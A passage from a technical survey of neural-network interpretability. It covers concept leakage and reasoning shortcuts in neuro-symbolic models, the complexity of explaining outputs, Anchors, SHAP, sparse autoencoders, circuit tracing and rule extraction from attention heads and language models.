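The simplest remedy is to train the detectors separately and round their results to yes or no. According to *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, such a model by definition cannot leak. *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* (2021) concludes that leakage may be a problem whatever form the concepts take. The disagreement is probably partly about definitions. Suppose a separately trained "wing" detector regularly misses the folded wings of swimming ducks. The later layers can then learn that a beak without wings means a duck. This rule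 describes the picture falsely, because the duck does have wings, even though nobody trained the detector to carry information about ducks.

Rounding also discards information about how certain a detector is. *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* keeps some of this information by running the detector several times with random units switched off, rounding each result, and averaging the final predictions. *Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* reports that leakage also falls when the design restricts which concepts can influence each other and the output.

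*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) argues that leakage isn't necessarily a fault. When the list of concepts is incomplete, a model needs other information to be accurate, and the paper argues that such a model is no less interpretable under any clear definition of interpretability. People can still correct the model's concepts if its training prepares it for that. The paper's test model had 22 activations for named concepts and 500 unnamed activations. This is a reasonable defence of the model, but it doesn't help the rules much, because a rule that mentions only the 22 named concepts leaves out whatever the unnamed activations contributed.

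### Reasoning shortcuts

Leakage can occur even when people have labelled the concepts in the training pictures. Such labels are expensive, so many hybrids are trained without them. People supply a rule and correct only the final output during training, hoping that each detector will come to respond to the concept it is named after.

The terms in a rule may not match what the network has learned to detect. *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* (Marconato, Morettin and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a self-driving car with the rule "stop if there is a pedestrian or a red light". Suppose the car's "red light" detector also responds to pedestrians. The car still stops whenever it should, because either condition is enough. But when it stops for a pedestrian, its explanation includes a red light that isn't there. Researchers call this a reasoning shortcut, meaning that the outputs are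 right and obey the rule although the detectors have learned the wrong concepts.

The mistake becomes dangerous if engineers reuse the detectors with another rule. An ambulance may cross a red light in an emergency, so one with these detectors could drive on when there are pedestrians in the road. A formal proof that the car always stops for pedestrians would be equally unreliable, because it would only show that the car stops when the detector named "pedestrian" fires.

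Marconato, Vergari and colleagues (2023), in *Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal*, show how to count the possible shortcuts. Let *g* be the true concepts in a picture, α(*g*) the concepts that the network detects, and β the rule that turns concepts into an output. Every output is correct if

β(α(*g*)) = β(*g*) for every combination *g* in the training data.

The car's two concepts have four possible combinations. The network must detect an empty road with no red light correctly, because only that combination lets the car go. It can detect each of the other three as any of the three combinations that make the car stop. That gives 1 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 ways to choose correctly between stopping and going every time, and 26 of them are shortcuts. More pictures would not help, since all four combinations are already in the data.

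| What training uses | Ways to get every output right | Shortcuts among them |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs only | 27 | 26 |
| Outputs and labels for pedestrians | 4 | 3 |
| Outputs and labels for both concepts | 1 | 0 |
| Outputs only, but each detector can respond only to its own object | 1 | 0 |

Training with labels for pedestrians makes the "pedestrian" detector correct, and it makes the "red light" detector correct when the road is empty. When there is a pedestrian, the car stops whether or not the light is red, so nothing in the training determines the "red light" detector's output. Training on the ambulance's rule as well would have the same effect as the pedestrian labels if an ambulance in an emergency had to stop only for pedestrians.

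In general, outputs alone cannot determine what the detectors mean if different combinations of concepts lead to the same output and the network is flexible enough to confuse them. The network may still learn the right concepts, but only by luck or because of some other feature of its design. *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning* (2026) treats the question as one a program can answer by checking whether the constraints allow exactly one assignment of meanings. It traces shortcuts to symmetries. In the driving rule, for example, swapping "pedestrian" and "red light" does not change any output.

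### How common shortcuts are

Marconato, Vergari and colleagues tested three kinds of hybrid on tasks where the training data contained every combination of concepts. On the parity problem with three inputs, every network that learned the task used a shortcut. When the task was to add two handwritten digits, 83% to 100% of the networks did. The shortcuts disappeared when the researchers forced each detector to depend on only one input or digit. This is easy with digits, because the same small network can read each one separately, but much harder with a street scene, where pedestrians and traffic lights appear in the same picture.

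Separate detectors were not enough when the training data left out most combinations. Trained on only 16 of the 100 possible pairs of digits, the three hybrids scored between 85 and 99 out of 100 on the sums but less than 1 on the digits. These are F1 scores, which fall with both missed and false detections. In another experiment, networks that learned only to add scored 0 on the digits, while networks that learned to add and multiply the same digits scored at least 98. A second task can therefore replace concept labels if it distinguishes concepts that the first task does not.

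Another test used real driving scenes with 21 concepts, such as whether the road is clear, and four possible actions. The hybrid always followed its rules in this test.

| What training used | F1 for actions | F1 for concepts |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs only | 71.4 | 39.4 |
| Outputs, and a penalty against always detecting the same concepts | 72.1 | 48.1 |
| Outputs and concept labels | 68.2 | 60.5 |
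| Outputs, concept labels and the penalty | 68.3 | 61.7 |

Concept labels made the detectors much better and the actions slightly worse. A developer who chose a model by its actions would therefore pick one of the two with the worst concept detection, whose explanations are the least trustworthy. Even with labels, the detectors scored about 60, so many of the reasons were wrong. This was partly due to errors in the labels, which marked the necessary concepts as absent in many pictures where the car could turn left.

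Shortcuts may affect conventional networks too. *A Neuro-Symbolic Benchmark Suite for Concept Quality and Reasoning Shortcuts* (2024) points out that a convolutional kernel could learn to detect both red lights and pedestrians. If ERIC or NeSyFOLD named the kernel after whichever appeared in the ten pictures that activated it most strongly, its rule would have the same fault as the car's explanation.

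### Admitting doubt and adding knowledge

Some later methods aim to make shortcuts visible rather than eliminate them. *BEARS Make Neuro-Symbolic Models Aware of their Reasoning Shortcuts* (2024) lowers a model's confidence in the concepts that a shortcut could affect. *A homotopy-type-theoretic generalization of neurosymbolic inference* (2026) describes the ideal as equal probability for all combinations of concepts that the data cannot distinguish. For the car, each of the three combinations that require stopping would get a probability of one third. This avoids unjustified confidence in a red light, but a passenger would learn only that there was a pedestrian, a red light or both, which already follows from the rule and the fact that the car stopped.

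More background knowledge can help, but a model may easily satisfy a rule without learning anything. *Differentiable Logic Programming to Mitigate Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Systems* (2026) notes that a model can satisfy "if P, then Q" by never detecting P. For example, a car that never detects a red light satisfies the rule "if the light is red, stop." *Soft Ontology Priors over Latent Concept Posteriors for Weakly Supervised Neuro-Symbolic Learning* (2026) adds knowledge from an ontology, a vocabulary that records how a subject's terms are related. In its experiments, the added knowledge helped only when the ontology resolved an ambiguity that the outputs had left open.

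An ontology can also make rules easier to read. In *Using Ontologies to Enhance Human Understandability of Global Post-hoc Explanations of Black-box Models*, Confalonieri and colleagues (2021) changed TREPAN to prefer tests on terms that are more general in the ontology. They compared the resulting trees with ordinary TREPAN trees by giving people four kinds of task. People understood the new trees significantly better, and the new trees matched the network almost as well as the ordinary ones. This is good evidence for premise 2 but little evidence for premise 4, because an ontology can define "vehicle" and place it above "car" without showing that a detector called "vehicle" responds to vehicles.

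### How to check a name

Giving a unit a meaningful name lets a reader check a rule against the input. If unit 106 is named "bed", a reader can look at the photograph and see whether there is a bed, which isn't possible when the rule only says "unit 106 is on". The name also lets people correct the detector's mistakes and reuse it for another task. These uses depend on the name being right, and a few striking pictures are weak evidence that it is.

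Suppose the ten pictures that most strongly activate a unit all show beds. On 1,000 new pictures, 200 of which contain a bed, the unit is on for 180 of the pictures with a bed and 240 of those without. It finds 90% of the beds, but only 180 of the 420 pictures that meet the rule's condition "bed" contain one, or 43%. Finding this out requires testing the unit on ordinary pictures, with the same cut-off that the rule uses.

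The test pictures also have to show separately the things that usually occur together. If pedestrians in the test set mostly stand near red lights, a detector that confuses the two will look better than it is. A tester needs pictures of pedestrians without red lights and of red lights without pedestrians, even if such scenes are rare on real roads.

Another check is to replace the detected concepts in the rule with the true ones. *Logic of Hypotheses* (2025) uses a related approach for grids of noughts, crosses and blanks, represented by handwritten digits. After training, the researchers named each unit after the symbol it consistently responded to, then evaluated the learned formulas using those names. *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* compares a model's accuracy with its own concepts and with the true ones. If the true concepts make the outputs worse, the model was relying on something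 the names leave out. The car's shortcut would pass this check because the driving rule also gives the right output for the true concepts. A tester therefore also has to compare the detected concepts directly with the true ones.

These checks need concept labels, which many developers hoped to avoid. But labelling a few hundred test pictures takes far less work than labelling a whole training set, and short rules leave fewer units to check. For NeSyViT's three rules about rooms, a tester would have to check only three units.

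## How well outputs can be explained without extracted rules

Extracting rules, measuring their fidelity, removing irrelevant conditions and checking the names in the rule set all take work. That work is worthwhile only if rules explain an output better than other methods do, which premise 5 assumes.

### The cost of answering questions about one output

Barceló and colleagues defined this comparison mathematically. They call one kind of model more interpretable than another if answering questions about its individual outputs takes less computation. They compared decision trees (along with a broader class in which branches can rejoin), single threshold units like the lender's, and networks with hidden layers of ReLU units. All the models took yes-or-no inputs.

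Computer scientists call a question easy if some method answers it in polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the model's size. For an NP-complete question, a computer can quickly check a proposed solution but, as far as anyone knows, may need exponentially many steps to find one. For a coNP-complete question, the same is true of checking and finding a counterexample. The other two classes in the table are probably harder than both.

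| Question about an output | Decision tree | Single unit | Network with hidden layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is the smallest change that flips it? | easy | easy | NP-complete |
| Do these input values guarantee it? | easy | easy | coNP-complete |
| What is the smallest set of values that guarantees it? | NP-complete | easy | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
| With only some values fixed, how many inputs lead to "yes"? | easy | #P-complete | #P-complete |

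Every question is easier to answer for trees than for networks, provided that these complexity classes differ, as most computer scientists believe. This is the best formal support for premise 5. Barceló and colleagues also prove that finding the smallest change is harder for networks with 36 layers than for networks with 6, under a further assumption of the same kind and a limit on the number of digits in the weights.

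The single unit is an exception to the pattern, because it has no rules and still does better than the tree on the third question. For the applicant who meets all three of the lender's conditions, a program sorts her values by weight: no arrears (1.1), home (1.0), stable income (0.9). The first gives 1.1, which is less than the required 1.5, but the first two give 2.1, so "no arrears and a home" is a smallest sufficient reason. The same order gives the smallest change that would reverse the decision. All three values total 3.0, which is 1.5 more than required. Losing her clean record would reduce that margin to 0.4, and losing the home as well would reduce it to −0.6. A tree has no weights to sort by, so a program may have to try a great many combinations. The tree does better on the last question, but a program can efficiently find a close approximation to the unit's count.

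"Easy" also depends on the model's size, which is the number of branches for a tree and the total length of the weights and biases for a network. A tree that exactly matches a network can be exponentially larger than it. For example, a network can solve the parity problem with 30 inputs using 30 hidden ReLU units, but a tree needs 2³⁰ leaves, or about a billion. Visiting every leaf once then takes about as long as running the network on every possible input, so the tree loses its advantage.

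The amount of computation needed to answer questions about a model is also a poor guide to how well people understand it. A tree with a million leaves counts as highly interpretable by this measure, although nobody could read it. Barceló and colleagues do not claim that their definition of interpretability is definitive, and they point out that most definitions refer to people. Their results also describe the worst case, so questions about a particular network may be much easier to answer than the table suggests.

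### Questions about the whole model

Bassan, Amir and Katz (2024), in *Local vs. Global Interpretability*, extended the comparison to global questions. Their global version of a sufficient reason is a set of features that determines the output for every input. The loan unit needs all three features, since each affects the decision for some applicant, while the network that decides by postcode alone needs only the postcode. An auditor could prove that a model ignores gender by finding such a set that leaves gender out.

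Researchers were surprised to find that for trees and networks, the smallest global set is easier to compute than the smallest reason for one output. For trees, computing the global set is easy, while computing the smallest reason for one output is NP-complete. This is because every model has exactly one minimal global set, but a single output can have exponentially many minimal reasons. For a single unit, however, the smallest reason for one output is easy to compute and the smallest global set is harder.

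The global question is easier partly because an answer can be correct with little detail. "Income, arrears and home ownership" correctly answers it for the loan unit, but omits that an applicant needs two of the three. An auditor who wants to know how the features combine still needs a rule or something equivalent.

One of their results is useful to a refused applicant. They call a value necessary if every sufficient reason for the output includes it, and they prove that a value is necessary exactly when changing it alone would flip the output. A lender can find every necessary value by running the network once for each input, with only that input changed. For the applicant with a stable income, arrears and no home, three runs are enough to find, without any rule, that either clearing the arrears or buying a home would secure the loan. The answer is exact for a network of any size. The method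 fails for an applicant who meets none of the conditions, because no single change would get her the loan. Testing every pair of changes would find the ones that would, but the number of runs grows quickly with the size of the combination.

### A rule for one output, without a rule set

Someone who does want a rule can also get one for a single output without extracting a rule set for the whole network. The best-known program for this is Anchors, which Ribeiro and colleagues introduced in 2018 and which supplied the rules in Cau and Spano's loan study. Two quantities describe a rule *A* for the output *M*(*x*):

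precision = P(*M*(*z*) = *M*(*x*), given that *z* meets the conditions of *A*)

coverage = P(*z* meets the conditions of *A*)

where *z* is a randomly drawn input. As calculated earlier, the reason "no arrears" has a precision of 75% for the loan unit. Its coverage is 50%, because half of the eight equally likely combinations meet it. Adding "and owns a home" raises the precision to 100% but halves the coverage to 25%. Anchors adds conditions until the estimated precision is high enough, and prefers rules with wide coverage.

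The program estimates precision by keeping the values in the rule, changing the others and running the model again. Bassan, Eliav and Gur (2025), in *Explain Yourself, Briefly!*, warn that this can create inputs unlike any in the model's training data, so the model's behaviour on them may be weak evidence about the rule. TREPAN had the same problem when it generated heart patients who could not exist.

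Researchers can get a guarantee instead of an estimate by using a verification tool, which either proves that a network gives the same output for every input in a given range or finds a counterexample.

*Local vs. Global Interpretability* takes the procedure that removed redundant conditions from the loan tree and applies it to any kind of model. The procedure drops one input value at a time and puts it back if the others no longer guarantee the output. Each check was a simple comparison of paths on the tree but is a coNP-complete problem on a network. An input with 30 values needs only 30 checks, however. The result is a minimal sufficient reason computed directly from the network, without a surrogate. It meets the standard of premise 3 more strictly than most extracted rules do. A different order of removal may produce a different reason, and finding the smallest one could take exponentially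 many checks. Bassan, Eliav and Gur prove that even getting reasonably close to the smallest size is intractable in the worst case. Researchers have mostly computed such reasons for simpler models and small networks.

Bassan, Eliav and Gur therefore train the network to supply the reason along with its answer. For each part of the input, a second output between 0 and 1 indicates whether that part belongs to the reason, with a cut-off of 0.5. During training, the network processes every example twice, the second time with everything outside the reason altered. Training minimises

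prediction error + λ × change in the answer on the second pass + ξ × size of the reason

so the network learns to pick out small parts of the input that preserve its answer. The table compares these reasons with those that Anchors found for ordinary networks. "Held" is the share of reasons that survived a test. For pictures, the test was a deliberate search for small changes to the other pixels that would alter the answer. For text, it was random replacement of the other words.

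| Task | Anchors: share of input | Anchors: held | Trained network: share of input | Trained network: held | Change in accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 9.0% | 97.5% | 1.4% | 99.3% | +0.15 |
| CIFAR-10 (small photographs) | 20.9% | 86.5% | 13.0% | 90.4% | −1.96 |
| ImageNet (large photographs) | 20.3% | 88.9% | 0.5% | 80.9% | −4.7 |
| Film reviews, good or bad | 1.1% | 89.1% | 49.7% | 95.7% | −0.87 |
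| Whether one sentence follows from another | 10% | 35.2% | 53.7% | 95.4% | −0.61 |

The trained networks give a reason almost instantly, while Anchors took about two minutes on average for each large photograph and reached a ten-minute limit on a fifth of the film reviews. But the networks' reasons are not guaranteed to hold, and almost one in five failed the test on large photographs. For film reviews, the reasons include half of the words, which is too many to explain much. Reasons made of scattered pixels are also hard to understand, because pixels lack the names that make a rule about arrears intelligible. The method also requires special training, so it cannot explain a network already in use.

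### Feature attribution

Feature attribution gives each input feature a score, whereas all the methods so far produce conditions or changes. LIME makes many altered copies of the input, runs the model on them, and fits a weighted sum that approximates the model near the original input. SHAP uses an idea from game theory. It measures how much the expected output changes as features are revealed one at a time, and averages each feature's changes over every possible order.

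For a weighted sum of unrelated inputs, SHAP's score is just the weight times the difference between the person's value and the average value. Suppose that half of all applicants meet each of the lender's conditions, so the average total is 0. The applicant with a stable income, arrears and no home then gets these scores:

- stable income: 0.9 × (1 − 0.5) = +0.45
- arrears: 1.1 × (0 − 0.5) = −0.55
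- no home: 1.0 × (0 − 0.5) = −0.50

The scores add up to −0.60, her actual total. Unlike the rule "at least 2 of 3", they show that her arrears hurt her slightly more than her lack of a home and that her income helped. A letter based on them would come closer than a minimal sufficient reason to what the Court of Justice wants people to learn about the use of their data.

In the parity problem, by contrast, a reader needs the rule to understand the output. Suppose an odd number of the eight inputs are 1. The chance of an odd number stays at 50% until the last input is known, then rises to 100%. Each input comes last in an eighth of the possible orders, so each gets a score of 0.5/8, or 1/16. A reader can't tell from eight equal scores that the answer depends on whether the number of ones is odd.

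*Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* also describes some practical weaknesses of LIME and SHAP. They often treat inputs as independent when the inputs are closely related, as income and postcode were in the lender's records. They can also rank the same inputs quite differently for models with similar accuracy, and users tend to trust the scores too much.

Researchers usually judge attributions by how correctly they reflect the model, assuming that more correct ones help people more. Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, tested this assumption on 200 people. Each participant saw a series of wavy curves and had to predict whether an AI would assign each one to class A or class B. The AI was simulated, so the researchers knew its rule exactly. A peak at a certain place in the curve meant A and a valley there meant B, but the place varied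 and the rest of the curve was full of similar peaks and valleys. A heatmap, made to look like a feature attribution, marked the place that mattered. Some participants saw an accurate heatmap, while others saw one that the researchers had shifted so that it only partly overlapped the right place.

Participants practised on 20 curves with feedback, then predicted the AI's answer for 20 more without it. Guessing would give 50%.

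| Overlap with the right place | Average share of correct predictions | Participants who could name the pattern |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 69.0% | 14 of 51 |
| 85% | 62.5% | 17 of 51 |
| 70% | 54.4% | 4 of 50 |
| 55% | 52.5% | 2 of 48 |

Predictions were clearly worse at 70% and 55% correctness than at 100%. The comparison between 100% and 85% was inconclusive, and 70% and 55% did not differ meaningfully. Small gains in correctness may therefore not matter to users, although four levels are too few to locate a threshold. People's impressions of their own understanding were unreliable. At 55%, where almost nobody could predict the AI, 37% still agreed that they understood how it worked.

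The result for perfect heatmaps is more relevant to premise 5. Only 23 of the 51 people who saw them predicted at least 80% of the answers correctly, and only 12 of those 23 could name the pattern. A perfect attribution showed participants where to look, but they had to work out for themselves the rule that peaks meant A and valleys meant B. Stating this rule would probably have helped most of them, but that is a guess, because no group in the experiment received a rule. Cau and Spano's loan study did compare rules with attributions, and neither clearly improved people's decisions.

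### Describing the activations directly

Unlike attributions and local rules, sparse autoencoders show what happens inside the network, by breaking up activations that encode several things at once. Suppose three units in a network have activations of 2, 1 and 3. Individually, these have no particular meaning. But if "arrears" has the pattern (1, 0, 1) and "home" has the pattern (0, 1, 1), the activations are exactly 2 × "arrears" + 1 × "home". The third unit is hard to interpret because it is part of both patterns.

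A sparse autoencoder is a small extra network that learns such patterns, called features, from a large number of activations. It rewrites a list of activations **x** as

**x** = *f*₁**d**₁ + *f*₂**d**₂ + … + *f*ₙ**d**ₙ + error

where each **d** is a pattern and each *f* is its strength. Training keeps the error small while leaving nearly all the strengths at 0. There are usually far more features than units, so each one can be more specific than a unit.

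Researchers now apply this to fairly large language models. *LLM Judges Can Encode More About Summary Quality Than Their Scores Report* (2026) used autoencoders with about 16,000 to 262,000 features on Gemma 3, a Google model with 27 billion parameters. The smallest autoencoder, applied to one layer, had an average of 43 to 46 active features when the model judged a summary. Only 132 to 152 different features were ever active across all 1,600 summaries. Explaining the model's behaviour on one narrow task may therefore require interpreting about 150 features rather than 16,000.

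Each feature still needs a name. People, or another language model, usually choose it by looking at the texts that activate the feature most, a method that has produced misleading names for parts of image networks. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (2026) shows how wrong a name can be. The researchers picked out features in the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model that were more active on reasoning texts. They then had a language model look for other explanations for 40 of these that did not seem to depend on particular words. None of the 40 met the criteria for a genuine reasoning feature.

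Circuit tracing follows how features in one layer activate features in the next. It replaces the model's feed-forward layers, where most of the mixing happens, with transcoders, which imitate a layer's output using the same kind of sparse features. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* gives the example of a sentence about Michael Jordan, in which one layer detects "Michael Jordan", another detects "sport", and together they activate "discussion about basketball". Researchers can test such an account by switching a feature off and checking whether the output changes as predicted, a kind of test seldom applied to extracted rules.

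In 2025, researchers used circuit tracing to follow how a language model arrives at a medical diagnosis. Boggust, Ren and colleagues note in *Semantic Regexes* (2025) that skilled people still had to relabel the features by hand. Each trace also covers only one text, and because transcoders only imitate the original layers, their fidelity is in question, as it is with extracted rules. Premise 5 therefore cannot rest on activations being unreadable, but reading them has many of the same drawbacks as reading rules.

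### Rules for attention heads

Attention heads in language models carry information from earlier words to the current one. Friedman, Bhaskar and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting Rule-Based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers*, point out that the usual circuit-tracing methods accept whatever attention pattern occurs in a given text and do not explain how it arises. Their paper describes the pattern with rules.

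For each word, a head divides its attention among that word and the earlier ones, in shares that add up to 1, and combines information from them according to those shares. Friedman and colleagues express both steps in terms of features from sparse autoencoders. To explain when an output feature *u* of the head becomes active, they calculate two scores:

- The attention score of a pair (*q*, *k*) measures how strongly feature *q* in the current word draws attention to a word with feature *k*.
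- The value score of *k* measures how much a word with feature *k* then raises or lowers *u*.

If both scores are high, the result is a skip-gram rule, "[*k*] … [*q*] → *u*", where the dots stand for any words in between. One feature in the first layer follows the rule "[If] … [then]" and is active at the word "then" in sentences that begin with "If". Another is active on many different texts about cars, and describing it takes a longer list of pairs, such as "vehicle" followed by "sober" or "cruise".

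A high attention score combined with a negative value score produces an absence rule. For example, one feature activates on "com" after "://", as in most web addresses, unless "twitter" appears. The word "twitter" receives more attention than "://" (0.097 against 0.079) but contributes almost nothing to the feature (−0.007 against 0.119). Because attention shares add up to 1, "twitter" takes attention away from "://", and the activation falls. Someone who looked only at the texts that activate this feature most would call it "end of a web address" and miss the exception.

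A counting rule can result when pairs of both kinds compete or when attention spreads over many words. For example, one feature becomes more active the more often "games" has appeared.

They applied the method to every attention head of GPT-2 small, a language model from 2019. The input autoencoder has 24,576 features, which allows about 600 million pairs, so they narrowed the search:

1. For each output feature, take the 100 features *k* with the highest value scores.
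2. For each of these, take the 100 features *q* with the highest attention scores, which leaves 10,000 pairs.
3. Rank the pairs, either by multiplying the two scores or by estimating from sample texts how much each pair affects the output feature.
4. Predict that the output feature is active if any of the top-ranked pairs occurs in the text.

About 100 skip-gram rules were enough to describe most of the features well. Ranking the rules by their effect on sample texts found more of the active cases with fewer rules, but produced more false alarms. In higher layers, the rules fitted worse and more were needed, which may be partly due to the autoencoder's features.

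Absence rules were common even in the first layer, where they affected over a fourth of the features according to the abstract and over a third according to the introduction. Across all layers, Friedman and colleagues found a distracting feature like "twitter" for most of the features they examined. Between 5% and 25% of the texts that matched a skip-gram rule also contained the distractor, and activations in those texts were lower on average. To check that the distractor was the cause, they added a distracting word to the beginning of other texts. The activation fell, and fell further with each extra copy.

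The test was fairly lenient. It used the texts that activated a feature most and random texts in which the feature was inactive. Random texts seldom resemble the active ones, so the test would rarely detect a rule that is too broad. The rules also predict only the head's output, and nobody has named the output features they predict.

The number of rules is also a problem. GPT-2 small has 144 attention heads, and the researchers trained an autoencoder with 2,048 features for each. At 100 rules per feature, a full description of the heads alone would take up to 29 million rules. Like Lal and Mithal's lists, such a description may work for one output (one rule was nearly enough for "then") but not as a global explanation.

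### Rules and activations are not opposites

Friedman and colleagues' work does not fit neatly into either of Premise 5's categories, explanations that use rules and explanations that do not. The conditions in their rules are activations, and the scores come from the network's weights, but the result is a list of if-then statements with exceptions. Under the classification in the 1995 survey by Andrews and colleagues, the method is decompositional, like M-of-N. The rules also add something to the activations, because the exception for "twitter" is hard to see in any list of examples.

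Boggust and colleagues use rule-like patterns to describe features. A pattern can require an exact word, any form of a word, or any member of a category such as colours, and can restrict matches to a context such as politics. On automatic tests with features from GPT-2 small and the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2, these patterns were about as accurate as descriptions in ordinary English, and they were more consistent. When a language model described the same feature several times from different examples, it produced an identical pattern 33.6% of the time, compared with 12.2% and 0% for two methods that used ordinary English.

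Boggust and colleagues then asked 24 AI specialists to write phrases that would activate a feature and one that narrowly would not. The patterns worked at least as well as English descriptions for 9 of 12 features. For a feature that responds to "expected to", the English description added that the phrase often indicates a prediction about the future, which misled one participant into thinking that a sentence about the *meaning* of the phrase would not count. But the pattern "days of the week" was too terse, and many participants wrote only "Monday", although the feature responds mainly to days within full sentences.

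Some networks may compute something close to a rule. *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?* (2026) studied sequences in which the third item repeats either the first (ABA) or the second (ABB). Three attention heads gave similar outputs for all sequences with the same pattern, regardless of the words, and transferring their activations from one text to another had the predicted effect. *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP* (2026) converted small language models into programs in RASP, a simple language whose operations mirror those of a transformer. The programs were often short and readable, but the models had learned artificial tasks, and the result applies to those that also worked on inputs longer than those in their training.

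Researchers have extracted rules from larger models only for narrow tasks. In *Neuron-Anchored Rule Extraction for Large Language Models via Contrastive Hierarchical Ablation*, Sovrano, Dominici and Langheinrich (2026) studied arithmetic in models with up to 7 billion parameters. They replaced single activations with their average values and looked for those whose replacement switched many answers between right and wrong. For each one, they extracted a rule predicting which problems it would affect, with conditions such as "the first number is divisible by 3" or "the result is between 175 and 200".

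| Model | Problems answered correctly | Influential activations found | Activations with a reliable rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-7B | 71.8% | 135 | 114 |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 55.2% | 40 | 12 |
| GPT-J-6B | 2.0% | 310 | 115 |

"Reliable" means a score of at least 0.70 on new problems, where 0 is guessing and 1 is perfect. For every problem a model had answered correctly, replacing at least one of these activations made the answer wrong. In a check on Qwen2-7B, the search found all 48 activations that spoiled at least half of the correct answers, but only 11 of the 168 that could correct wrong ones.

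These rules have been tested by intervention, so they have better support than a surrogate that only matches outputs. But they only predict when disturbing an activation will change an answer, and don't explain how the model arrives at the answer.
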